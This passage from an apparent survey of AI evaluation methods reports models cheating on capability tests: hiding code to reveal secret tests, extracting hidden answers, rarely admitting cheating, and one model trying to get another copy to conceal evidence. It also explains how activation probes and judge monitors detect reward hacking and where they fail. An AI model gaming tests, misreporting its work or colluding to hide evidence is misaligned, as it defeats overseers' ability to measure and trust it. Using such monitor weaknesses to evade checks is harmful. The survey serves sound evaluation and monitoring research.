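These rates do not measure how much cheating inflates UK AISI's published scores. Its staff review the logs by hand before publishing a capability result, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its reported successes came from cheating.

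### Self-report and written reasoning as evidence

UK AISI also tried asking models whether they had cheated, which takes much less work than scanning logs, and found that they did not consistently admit to attempts. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they reported the action, they often presented it as allowed, which UK AISI notes may be an honest misunderstanding of the rules. An evaluator who relied on confessions would miss many attempts either way, but concealment is a more serious concern than a misunderstanding, which may need clearer instructions.

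A scanner that read only the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would also have missed many cases. Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote no reasoning. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action. Such a scanner could therefore have caught at most 13% of the attempts by Opus 4.7 and 60% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only attempts that UK AISI's judge detected, so they exclude any that were not evident from the reasoning or the actions.

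Even when a model's reasoning mentioned the rules, the model sometimes broke them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether using a certain interface would break the rules, then chose another forbidden action. A passage like this shows that the model was aware of the rule, which the action alone can't show, but the absence of such a passage shows very little. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for interpreting actions that a scanner has already flagged than for finding them.

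### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was rare enough in CAISI's logs to leave most scores nearly unchanged, but it made METR's (2026) main result for GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. METR tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

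METR detected cheating at a higher rate in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
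|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The first estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The last estimate is at least 24 times as high. Its upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, far longer than any task in the test.

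The estimated horizon can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating runs. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with three honest passes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. The estimated horizon is then below, at or above eight hours, respectively. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so the longest ones largely determine its estimate. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of these long tasks.

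Counting cheating runs as failures measures how often the model solves the task within the rules, but it probably understates what the model can do, because Jain's test of Opus 4.8 suggested that a model can often solve on its own the tasks whose solutions it has copied. Discarding the runs would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them removes likely failures and raises the estimate. Counting them as successes mixes skill at exploiting the test with skill at the intended work.

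METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. The log analysis contributed by showing that the usual number was unreliable, but it could not provide a better one. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

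METR nevertheless finds it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. OpenAI had found and shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. In METR's view, this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. This argument is limited because we can't tell from the incidents OpenAI caught how many it missed. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Testing for that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.

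## Experiments with probes that read a model's internal activations

Claude Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning in most of the runs where UK AISI caught it cheating. An activation probe works without any written output and can produce a score before the model acts.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and each layer gives the token a new list of activations, h. In Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, h contains 2,560 numbers for each token at each of 42 layers. The probe reads h at a chosen layer and computes

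s = σ(w·h + b)

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight in w and adds up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For example, if h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

To find w and b, researchers collect activations hᵢ from labelled examples, with yᵢ = 1 for the behaviour they want to detect and yᵢ = 0 for everything else. They start from arbitrary values and repeat the update

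w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)hᵢ and b ← b + η Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)

where η is a small step size. If a bad example scores too low, the update moves w towards its activations. If a harmless example scores too high, the update moves w away from them. The language model itself doesn't change.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio (2016), who used them to find out what information each layer of a network contains. Researchers later used probes to detect misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes probes for models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probes' training examples were as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". The probes reached an AUROC above 0.99. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad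 example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. However, a model that starts to misbehave without being deliberately trained to may have different internal activations.

### From token scores to a score for the run

A probe produces a score for every token, and an evaluator has to combine these into one score for a step or a run. Let uⱼ = w·hⱼ + b be the raw score of token j, before σ. The simplest rule is the mean of all n raw scores. Another is a moving average,

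mⱼ = αuⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁

whose highest value becomes the score of the run. A third rule takes the mean of every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. The last simply takes the highest single token.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, harmless tokens have a raw score of −2, and any score above 0 raises an alarm. The table compares a text that contains ten suspicious tokens in a row, each with a score of 4, with a harmless text in which one stray token scores 4.

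| Rule | Ten suspicious tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| Highest moving average (α = 0.5) | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 4.00 | −1.40 |
| Highest token | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The mean misses the suspicious passage because 990 harmless tokens dilute it. The moving average and the maximum catch it but also flag the stray token. Only the ten-token mean gets both cases right, but it would do worse if the suspicious tokens were scattered through the text.

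### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues met the same problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini's users can submit very long prompts, so the researchers tested the probes on attack requests hidden in large collections of program code and on harmless coding requests averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

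| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token mean | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token instead of weighting them all equally. This didn't help much with long prompts until the researchers restricted the weighted average to ten tokens at a time, and they selected that version for further experiments. The long prompts were synthetic, so the test shows that the probe can find a short attack request in a lot of code, but not how it handles an attack that develops gradually.

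On other kinds of prompt, the selected probe did better than the judge in some cases and worse in others. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation (the judge missed 14%) and 42% of attacks disguised as stories (the judge missed 21%). But it missed only 2% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards (the judge missed 9%), and it wrongly flagged 7% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity (the judge flagged 14%). The probe also cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

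Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a *cascade* with two thresholds. The cascade passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper threshold, and sends the rest to the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a cascade could achieve a slightly lower overall error than the judge alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the difference in error was within the margin of uncertainty. Google has since used these findings in probes that run in Gemini.

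These probes check what users ask for. Most of the evidence on whether a probe can also detect what an agent is doing comes from smaller models.

### Reward hacking in coding runs

Papers on activations usually call an agent's cheating *reward hacking*. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in up to three turns. Their instructions permitted shortcuts such as rewriting the tests, because without this permission the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs. They collected 173,561 runs, and GPT-5.4 labelled most of them. A person checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97% of them.

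The main probe reads two layers and averages the eight highest token scores. Its AUROC was 0.987 when the researchers compared only runs on the same problem, so the probe could not score well just by recognising problems where cheating is likely. But a simple classifier reached 0.985 without activations, using 22 features of the finished code and tests. The activations therefore add little for an evaluator who already has the final files. Combining both kinds of evidence with two variants of the probe gave 0.997.

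The activations helped more when the agent could not edit the tests and had to hide the shortcut in its solution. In that setting, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.973 for the file classifier. The probe can also run before the files are finished. Three quarters of the way through the agent's last turn, the probe's AUROC was already 0.949. The agent may have written the shortcut by then, so this doesn't mean that the probe detected cheats in advance.

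Jiang and colleagues also found that the choice of label can make a probe unreliable. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, but another test still fails. If researchers label only successful cheats as bad, this run counts as harmless in the training data, and the probe learns to give such attempts low scores. On problems with editable tests, probes trained this way detected attempts with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65, so some did far worse than guessing. When attempts were labelled as bad, the same kinds of probe reached 0.96 or more. The successful cheats came from only 20 problems, which probably lowered the first set of scores, and the gap was much smaller when the agent could not edit the tests.

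Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used labels that were easier to obtain. They trained one version of a model on ordinary examples and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a probe to identify which version had produced a given activation. When they applied the probe to other versions, trained on mixtures of the two kinds of example, its classifications matched GPT-4o's judgments of the answers fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. But the labels record only which model wrote a text, so the probe may respond to any difference between the two versions, including style. It may also flag a harmless answer because a model trained on reward hacking wrote it.

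### A suspicious state without a suspicious action

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, two of the same researchers (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) then tested such a probe on agents. They used a text game of household tasks and added actions that let the agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete. At each step, they used the activations from the agent's reasoning to predict its next action.

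The probe's scores alone predicted bad actions of any kind, including invalid moves, only slightly better than guessing (AUROC 0.565). Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word and facts about the situation, such as the step number and the previous action, raised the AUROC to 0.667. The probe's scores alone predicted explicit cheating better (AUROC 0.769), and adding the other information did not improve on that.

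The probe had an AUROC of 0.769, and flagging the 20% of steps with the highest scores would catch 68% of the cheats. But only about 2.5% of the steps were cheats, so more than 90% of the flags would be wrong. Out of 1,000 steps, the probe would flag 200 and catch 17 of the 25 cheats.

The model that cheated most was also not the one with the highest average scores. It was trained on an even mixture of ordinary and reward-hacking examples and cheated in 45% of cases by the researchers' measure, far more than the version trained only on reward hacking. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the activations show a general tendency, and that the situation determines whether the model acts on it. For example, an agent can't choose an easy grader if none is available. This is plausible, but the probe may also have learned to recognise how each version was trained, since its labels would encourage that.

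### Agents stuck in loops

Probes can also target behaviour other than cheating. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) built one to detect when an agent repeats itself, drifts off the task or gets stuck. The probe computes a score from the average activations of the last ten tokens at layer 28 of Gemma 4 E4B. When the score exceeds 0.55 at a regular check, the system adds a hint to the agent's instructions.

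The probe reached an AUROC of 0.840 on only 35 labelled examples, 10 of which showed an agent in trouble. With so few examples, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.16. The researchers also picked layer 28 because it scored best of four layers on those same examples, so 0.840 is probably too high. They used Gemma itself, rather than people, to label the examples. A second round of data collection produced only three examples of an agent in trouble, too few to calculate a score.

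The probe scored 1.000 on the training examples at every layer. This is expected, because a linear probe with 2,560 weights can almost always separate 35 examples perfectly, even when the labels are random. Training the same probe on random labels is therefore a useful check. If it scores nearly as well on them, we can learn little from its score on the real labels.

Khan and Khan also tested whether the hints helped. The average effect over six tasks was positive, but it came largely from one task, a logical paradox. The agent did worse with the hints on another philosophical puzzle, and they made no difference on two tasks. The researchers advise against using the system on structured tasks such as designing an algorithm, but their results for the individual tasks don't support this, since the probe-based version helped on one of the two structured tasks and had no effect on the other.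 The study shows that such a system can be built, but it provides little evidence about whether the system works, because Gemma again graded its own work and there were three runs per condition.

### Why rare false alarms add up

Agents take many steps, and each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If a run has 1,000 steps and they are independent, the chance that a harmless run raises at least one alarm is

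1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose that 1 run in 100 is bad and the probe catches 90% of the bad runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 6,260 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 1.4% of the flagged runs are bad.

One remedy is to set the threshold for whole runs, by taking the highest score in each harmless run and choosing a threshold that only, say, 1% of these runs exceed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor with a threshold set on harmless runs in a similar way. If each run has 1,000 independent steps, a limit of 1% per run allows only about one false alarm in 100,000 steps, so the threshold must be much stricter and the probe will miss more bad runs. Another remedy is to have a judge read the flagged runs. The table assumes that the stricter threshold catches 50 of the 100 bad runs instead of 90. It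 also assumes that the judge confirms 80% of the bad runs and 5% of the harmless runs it reads, and that its errors are unrelated to the probe's.

| Rule | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at any step | 90 | 6,260 | 1.4% |
| Alarm at any step, then judge | 72 | 313 | 19% |
| Threshold per run | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Threshold per run, then judge | 40 | 5 | 89% |

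The judge has to read 6,350 runs under the rule in the second row and only 149 under the rule in the last. A person can take the last rule's flags seriously, but it misses 60 of the 100 bad runs. The best rule depends on how harmful it is to miss a bad run compared with the work of reading another run.

A judge may do worse than this on long runs. *Classifier context rot* reports that Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. A probe could help by selecting which steps the judge reads, although the judge might then lack the context to understand them.

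### When steps are correlated

The figure of 63% depends on the steps being independent, and in a real run they are not. The model rereads much of the same conversation at every step, so a passage that triggers a false alarm once may trigger it again. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits. If each of n steps has a false alarm rate p, the rate R for the whole run satisfies

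p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, R can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% when all false alarms fall in the same few runs, and 100% when every harmless run has exactly one false alarm.

Suppose alarms always come in blocks of 20 steps. A run then has 50 independent blocks, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. In the example above, the probe would flag about 480 harmless runs instead of 6,260, and its precision would be 16% instead of 1.4%. Correlation therefore often makes the problem smaller than in the simple calculation. But the error rate per step isn't enough to work out R, however precisely it is measured, so evaluators have to count alarms in complete harmless runs.

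Correlation also concentrates false alarms in certain kinds of task. The average false-alarm rate might be low even when nearly every run of one harmless kind of task raises an alarm.

### A good AUROC and a useless alarm

Gao tested how well probes work as alarms for agents. In the main experiment, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result that contained a malicious instruction, such as a command hidden in a message. Before the agent's next action, the probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao set the thresholds so that at most 5% or 10% of cases would have one or more false alarms during harmless attempts.

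One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. This can happen because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while an alarm uses only one. A probe can rank most bad attempts above most harmless ones and still give its highest scores to a few harmless attempts. A threshold strict enough to exclude those harmless attempts also excludes the bad ones.

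Gao had chosen a different probe as the main one in advance. It caught 2 of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and 20 at the 10% threshold. But at the 10% threshold, it also raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the test cases had been like those Gao used to set the threshold, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The test cases came from different user tasks, so the scores had most likely shifted between tasks.

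Setting a reliable threshold also takes more harmless runs than one might expect. Suppose an evaluator uses the highest score among m harmless runs as the threshold. The chance that more than a share α of future harmless runs will exceed it is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To bring this chance down to 5%, the evaluator needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This comes to 59 runs for a false alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The runs must be independent and similar to future ones, so repeating one task 299 times does not count. Another of Gao's experiments, with an agent that used a web application, had only 23 independent harmless tasks, and Gao set no threshold.

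The main experiment was small and, unusually, treated ten attempts as one unit. With only one attempt per case, the results varied a lot from one set of attempts to another. Gao's other two tests didn't involve agents and had better results. In one, a monitor had to recognise high-stakes prompts. At the 5% threshold, it caught 38% of them from the text alone and 64% when it also used activations. For the agent with the malicious instructions, adding activations to the text didn't improve the results.

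### Running probes inside a serving engine

A probe has to work inside the *serving engine*, the software that runs the model, to act on an alarm during a run. At each step, the engine combines tokens from different users' requests into one large batch, and the composition of the batch changes constantly. A probe that reads the third row of the batch may read activations from one user's text at one step and from another's soon after.

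*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that solves this problem for vLLM, a widely used serving engine. At every step, the library reads the engine's schedule to work out which request and token each row of activations belongs to. A configuration file specifies which layers and tokens the probe should receive. For some models, vLLM stores the activation vector in two parts, which Undercurrent adds together. Code that reads only the first part gets a vector quite different from those the probe was trained on.

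The user has to choose between two ways of reading activations. In *blocking* mode, the model waits for the probe's result before continuing, so the probe can stop the request. The user can set a time limit and choose whether a timeout counts as a pass or an alarm. In vLLM, the model still writes at least one more token after an alarm, but the request usually stops in time to prevent a harmful tool call if the alarm comes before the model finishes writing the call. However, a wait in vLLM delays every request in the batch, including those of other users.

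In *asynchronous* mode, the library copies the activations to a queue and the model continues without waiting for the probe. If the probe is slow, the queue can fill up. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model took. When the library discarded whatever didn't fit in the queue, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of the activations. When the library made the model wait for space, the probe missed nothing, but the model's speed fell by about half.

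| | Blocking | Asynchronous, discards overflow | Asynchronous, waits for space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop the model before its next step | Yes, or shortly after | No | No |
| Slow probe delays the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probe sees every activation | Yes, unless it times out | No | Yes |

The discarded activations are a serious problem for an evaluator, because a probe may raise no alarm only because it missed the important tokens. Undercurrent counts these losses, and an evaluator should publish the count with the result. If nobody needs to stop the run, the evaluator can avoid the problem by saving the exact tokens and passing them through the same model afterwards. Jiang and colleagues did this with the agent's finished files and got an AUROC of 0.998, though it required an extra pass through the model.

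The probe itself needs little computing. Khatri ran GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, on a laptop without a graphics processor and found that eight small neural networks in blocking mode added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or about 2.7%. Each token takes less time on the hardware that serves large models, so the same delay would be a larger share there, but Khatri gives no figures for it. Gao found that copying out one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters added less than 0.1% to the time for a batch of eight, not counting the probe's own work. According to *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, OpenAI already runs classifiers on the activations of every token its models write and passes suspicious cases on for closer investigation, so at least one large developer evidently finds the added computing acceptable.

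### New tasks and updated models

Most probes do best on data like their training data. When Jiang and colleagues tested their main probe in a different coding environment, its AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.634. An attention probe trained on the same runs reached 0.917 there, although it had scored slightly lower than the main probe in the original environment. The researchers could not have used the original results to pick the better probe for the new environment. *Rogue AI agents* reports that probes for sandbagging also did worse on larger models and harder tasks.

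A probe can also work less well after the developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models, changed the models and tested the same probes again. When the models' weights were stored with less precision, which developers do to save memory, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of the tests. After further training, it fell by that much in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information declined most and those for refusals least.

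The information was usually still there, since a new probe trained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, but the model now encoded it in a different direction. In a repair test on 111 selected damaged probes, Duan repaired all of them by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no new labels. Someone has to notice the damage before repairing it, so an evaluator who uses a probe on a commercial model needs to know when the developer has changed the model.

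### What a decodable signal shows

A probe that scores well on new examples can decode the label from the activations, but the model may not use that information. A model that reads a task with editable tests will probably represent that the tests are editable, whether or not it intends to edit them. If most of the cheating in the probe's training data involves editable tests, the probe may learn to detect the opportunity instead of the cheating. Comparing runs on the same problem, as Jiang and colleagues did, rules out this particular mistake.

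To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Wilhelm and Kao estimated a direction d that separates reward hacking from ordinary behaviour and subtracted it while the agent worked:

h ← h − αd

where α sets the strength of the change. This reduced cheating in some of the models trained on mixed examples, which suggests that the direction does affect behaviour there. It is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because a change to the activations can disrupt other abilities that the agent needs in order to cheat.

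Activations can't contain more information about the agent's situation than the text the model has read and written, because the model computes them from that text. Gao points out that an ideal reader of the full text could therefore predict the agent's behaviour at least as well as any probe. Real judges are far from ideal, and they often don't get the full text, for example when a provider withholds the reasoning. A probe is useful if it detects something an affordable judge would miss, so the fair comparison is with a judge or text classifier that has the same information at the same moment. Models and users can also evade a probe.

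All of these tests require access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models. The experiments on agents by Jiang, Wilhelm, Khan, Gao and their colleagues all used small open-weight models. The error rates they measured may not hold for the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

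## Experiments on separating what an agent can do from what a test draws out

Even an error-free probe would describe only the runs the evaluator carried out. A score depends on the scaffold, budget and grader as well as the model, so it can change a lot while the model stays the same. Researchers have measured these changes by varying one part at a time.

### Why the best score is only a lower bound

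A score obtained without cheating is a lower bound on what the model can do. Trying more setups may raise this bound, but it can't establish an upper bound, because the next prompt or tool might work where all the earlier ones failed. Statistics can't establish one either, because the setups evaluators try are not a random sample of those users will build later.

Even the lower bound can be wrong if the evaluator picks the highest of many scores. Suppose each of ten setups gives the model a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 8 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 62% on average. The evaluator can avoid this error by running the winning setup again and reporting the second score. The bound also fails if the grader accepts wrong answers or the agent cheats.

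### Changing the scaffold

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 of the questions, with three scaffolds and three attempts per question. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In another, the same model fills three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out.

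The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. However, ReAct also came with different tools (a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor), so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole gap. A fault in Anthropic's interface also ended nearly a fifth of Opus's runs with the planner, actor and rater. Starace excluded these runs, and counting them as failures shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. Excluding them is reasonable, but it would exaggerate the gap if the fault occurred mostly on difficult questions.

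The two scaffolds with planning had identical tools, so tools can't explain a difference between their scores. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it planned first and then executed, and 75% with the planner, actor and rater, though the margins of error overlap. But on the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, scored only 23% when it planned first, clearly less than with either of the other scaffolds.

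Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points. Stronger models therefore don't necessarily have a smaller elicitation gap, at least on tasks that are still difficult for them. All the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the scores don't measure their best performance.

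Starace also cites an older result by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. In *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026), a new scaffold raised the score of the much later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 43.7% to 62.2% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The same scaffold raised MiniMax M2.5's score by only 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, where that model already scored 75.8% with a minimal scaffold.

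*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists published scores on SWE-bench Verified for models run with different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores range from 52.8% to 63.7% across three scaffolds, and Gemini 3 Pro's range from 74.2% to 76.2% across two. The narrower range is only weak evidence that newer models need less help from the scaffold, because it covers fewer scaffolds and the survey combines results from different teams.

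### When the ranking changes

A scaffold can also change which model looks better. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks where agents reproduce published results.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Scaffold from the model's developer | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |
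| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 is nearly 49 points ahead of GPT-5.4. With the developers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead, though with 39 tasks the difference could be chance. Evaluators can't correct for the scaffold by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because CORE-Agent suits one model and not the other. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting with OpenCode than in the other two columns, so its row is not a perfectly controlled comparison.

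In the logs, GPT-5.4 used image recognition to read answers from a figure in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in its developer's scaffold. This helps to explain the low score. When agents read figures because the code had failed, they were right only about half the time, though reading figures usually works if the agent has first run the original code successfully.

In contrast, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that scaffolds explained little of the variation in agents' success. They used a statistical model of success to analyse more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the scientific task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

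These shares depend on what the researchers varied. They compared only two scaffolds, ReAct and a standard tool-calling loop, which are quite similar, but their three models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffold's share would probably have been larger if they had tested three similar models with very different scaffolds. Still, their result suggests that replacing one simple loop with another rarely matters much.

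### What several scaffolds can solve together

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five strong scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 software problems of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 problems (49%). At least one scaffold solved 184, but all five solved only 52. GPT-4o could therefore solve at least 61% of the problems with the right scaffold for each.

Hao and colleagues attribute the 37 additional problems to the scaffolds, but some of them may be due to luck. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time, even with the same scaffold. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to run the best scaffold five times and count how many problems it solved at least once.

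The same caution applies to CORE-Bench. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two scaffolds had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task with at least one scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues point out that a program that always chose the best scaffold for each task would therefore score 100%. Such a program would need to know in advance which scaffold will succeed, so the 100% shows what the models can do at least once, not what a user could expect from them.

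### Token budgets

A token limit can stop an agent that would have succeeded with more tokens. UK AISI had seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, attack two simulated computer networks. Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by roughly the same amount. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

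The attack on the larger network had 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 of them on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run in the study reached 22. An evaluator who tested the models only with this smaller budget would have seen the progress between them but greatly underestimated how far the newest one could get.

UK AISI later tested larger budgets in software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare as well as cybersecurity. It found that tests with fixed budgets can underestimate models' abilities, especially those of newer models. The Decoder reports that success rates rose by up to 25%, and that models needed more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes a warning from the institute's briefing that "the most informative evaluations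 may be expensive".

Raising an agent's token limit doesn't always improve its success rate. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling the limit on Cybench from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model's success rate. At the lower limit, only 19% of its failed attempts had used up the budget. A higher limit could not directly help the other 81%, unless the agent had given up early to save tokens. An evaluator can therefore check the logs for exhausted budgets before paying for longer runs.

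Finished runs can also be used to estimate how an agent would have scored with a smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a run as a success at a given limit only if the agent succeeded before reaching it. On Cybench, most models gained little after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after more than 800. This method requires no extra runs, and it compares the same attempts at every limit. But it can't predict results for larger budgets, and an agent may work differently if it is told its budget is smaller.

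### Old models and missing settings in published research

Many published results describe models that were already out of date when researchers tested them. *Frontier Lag* measures this on a capability index where GPT-5 scores 150. Its September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers, of which 12,668 tested models it could place on the index. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Starace cites 4,766 papers and a gap of 10.85 points, probably from an earlier version.

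The gap depends on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't mention. Among the 746 papers that gave the date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than most, and the audit may also have estimated dates that were too late for the others, which would make their models look older than they were.

The index gap also measures which model a paper tested, not how well the researchers elicited its abilities. On elicitation, the audit mainly provides evidence of poor reporting. For example, only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The audit didn't repeat any of the experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or setup.

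### τ-Bench Airline and pass^k

In τ-Bench Airline, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. A customer-service agent should get the same request right every time, so the benchmark's usual measure is *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If the agent succeeds in cᵢ of nᵢ attempts at task i, and the benchmark has T tasks, the estimate is

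pass^k = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

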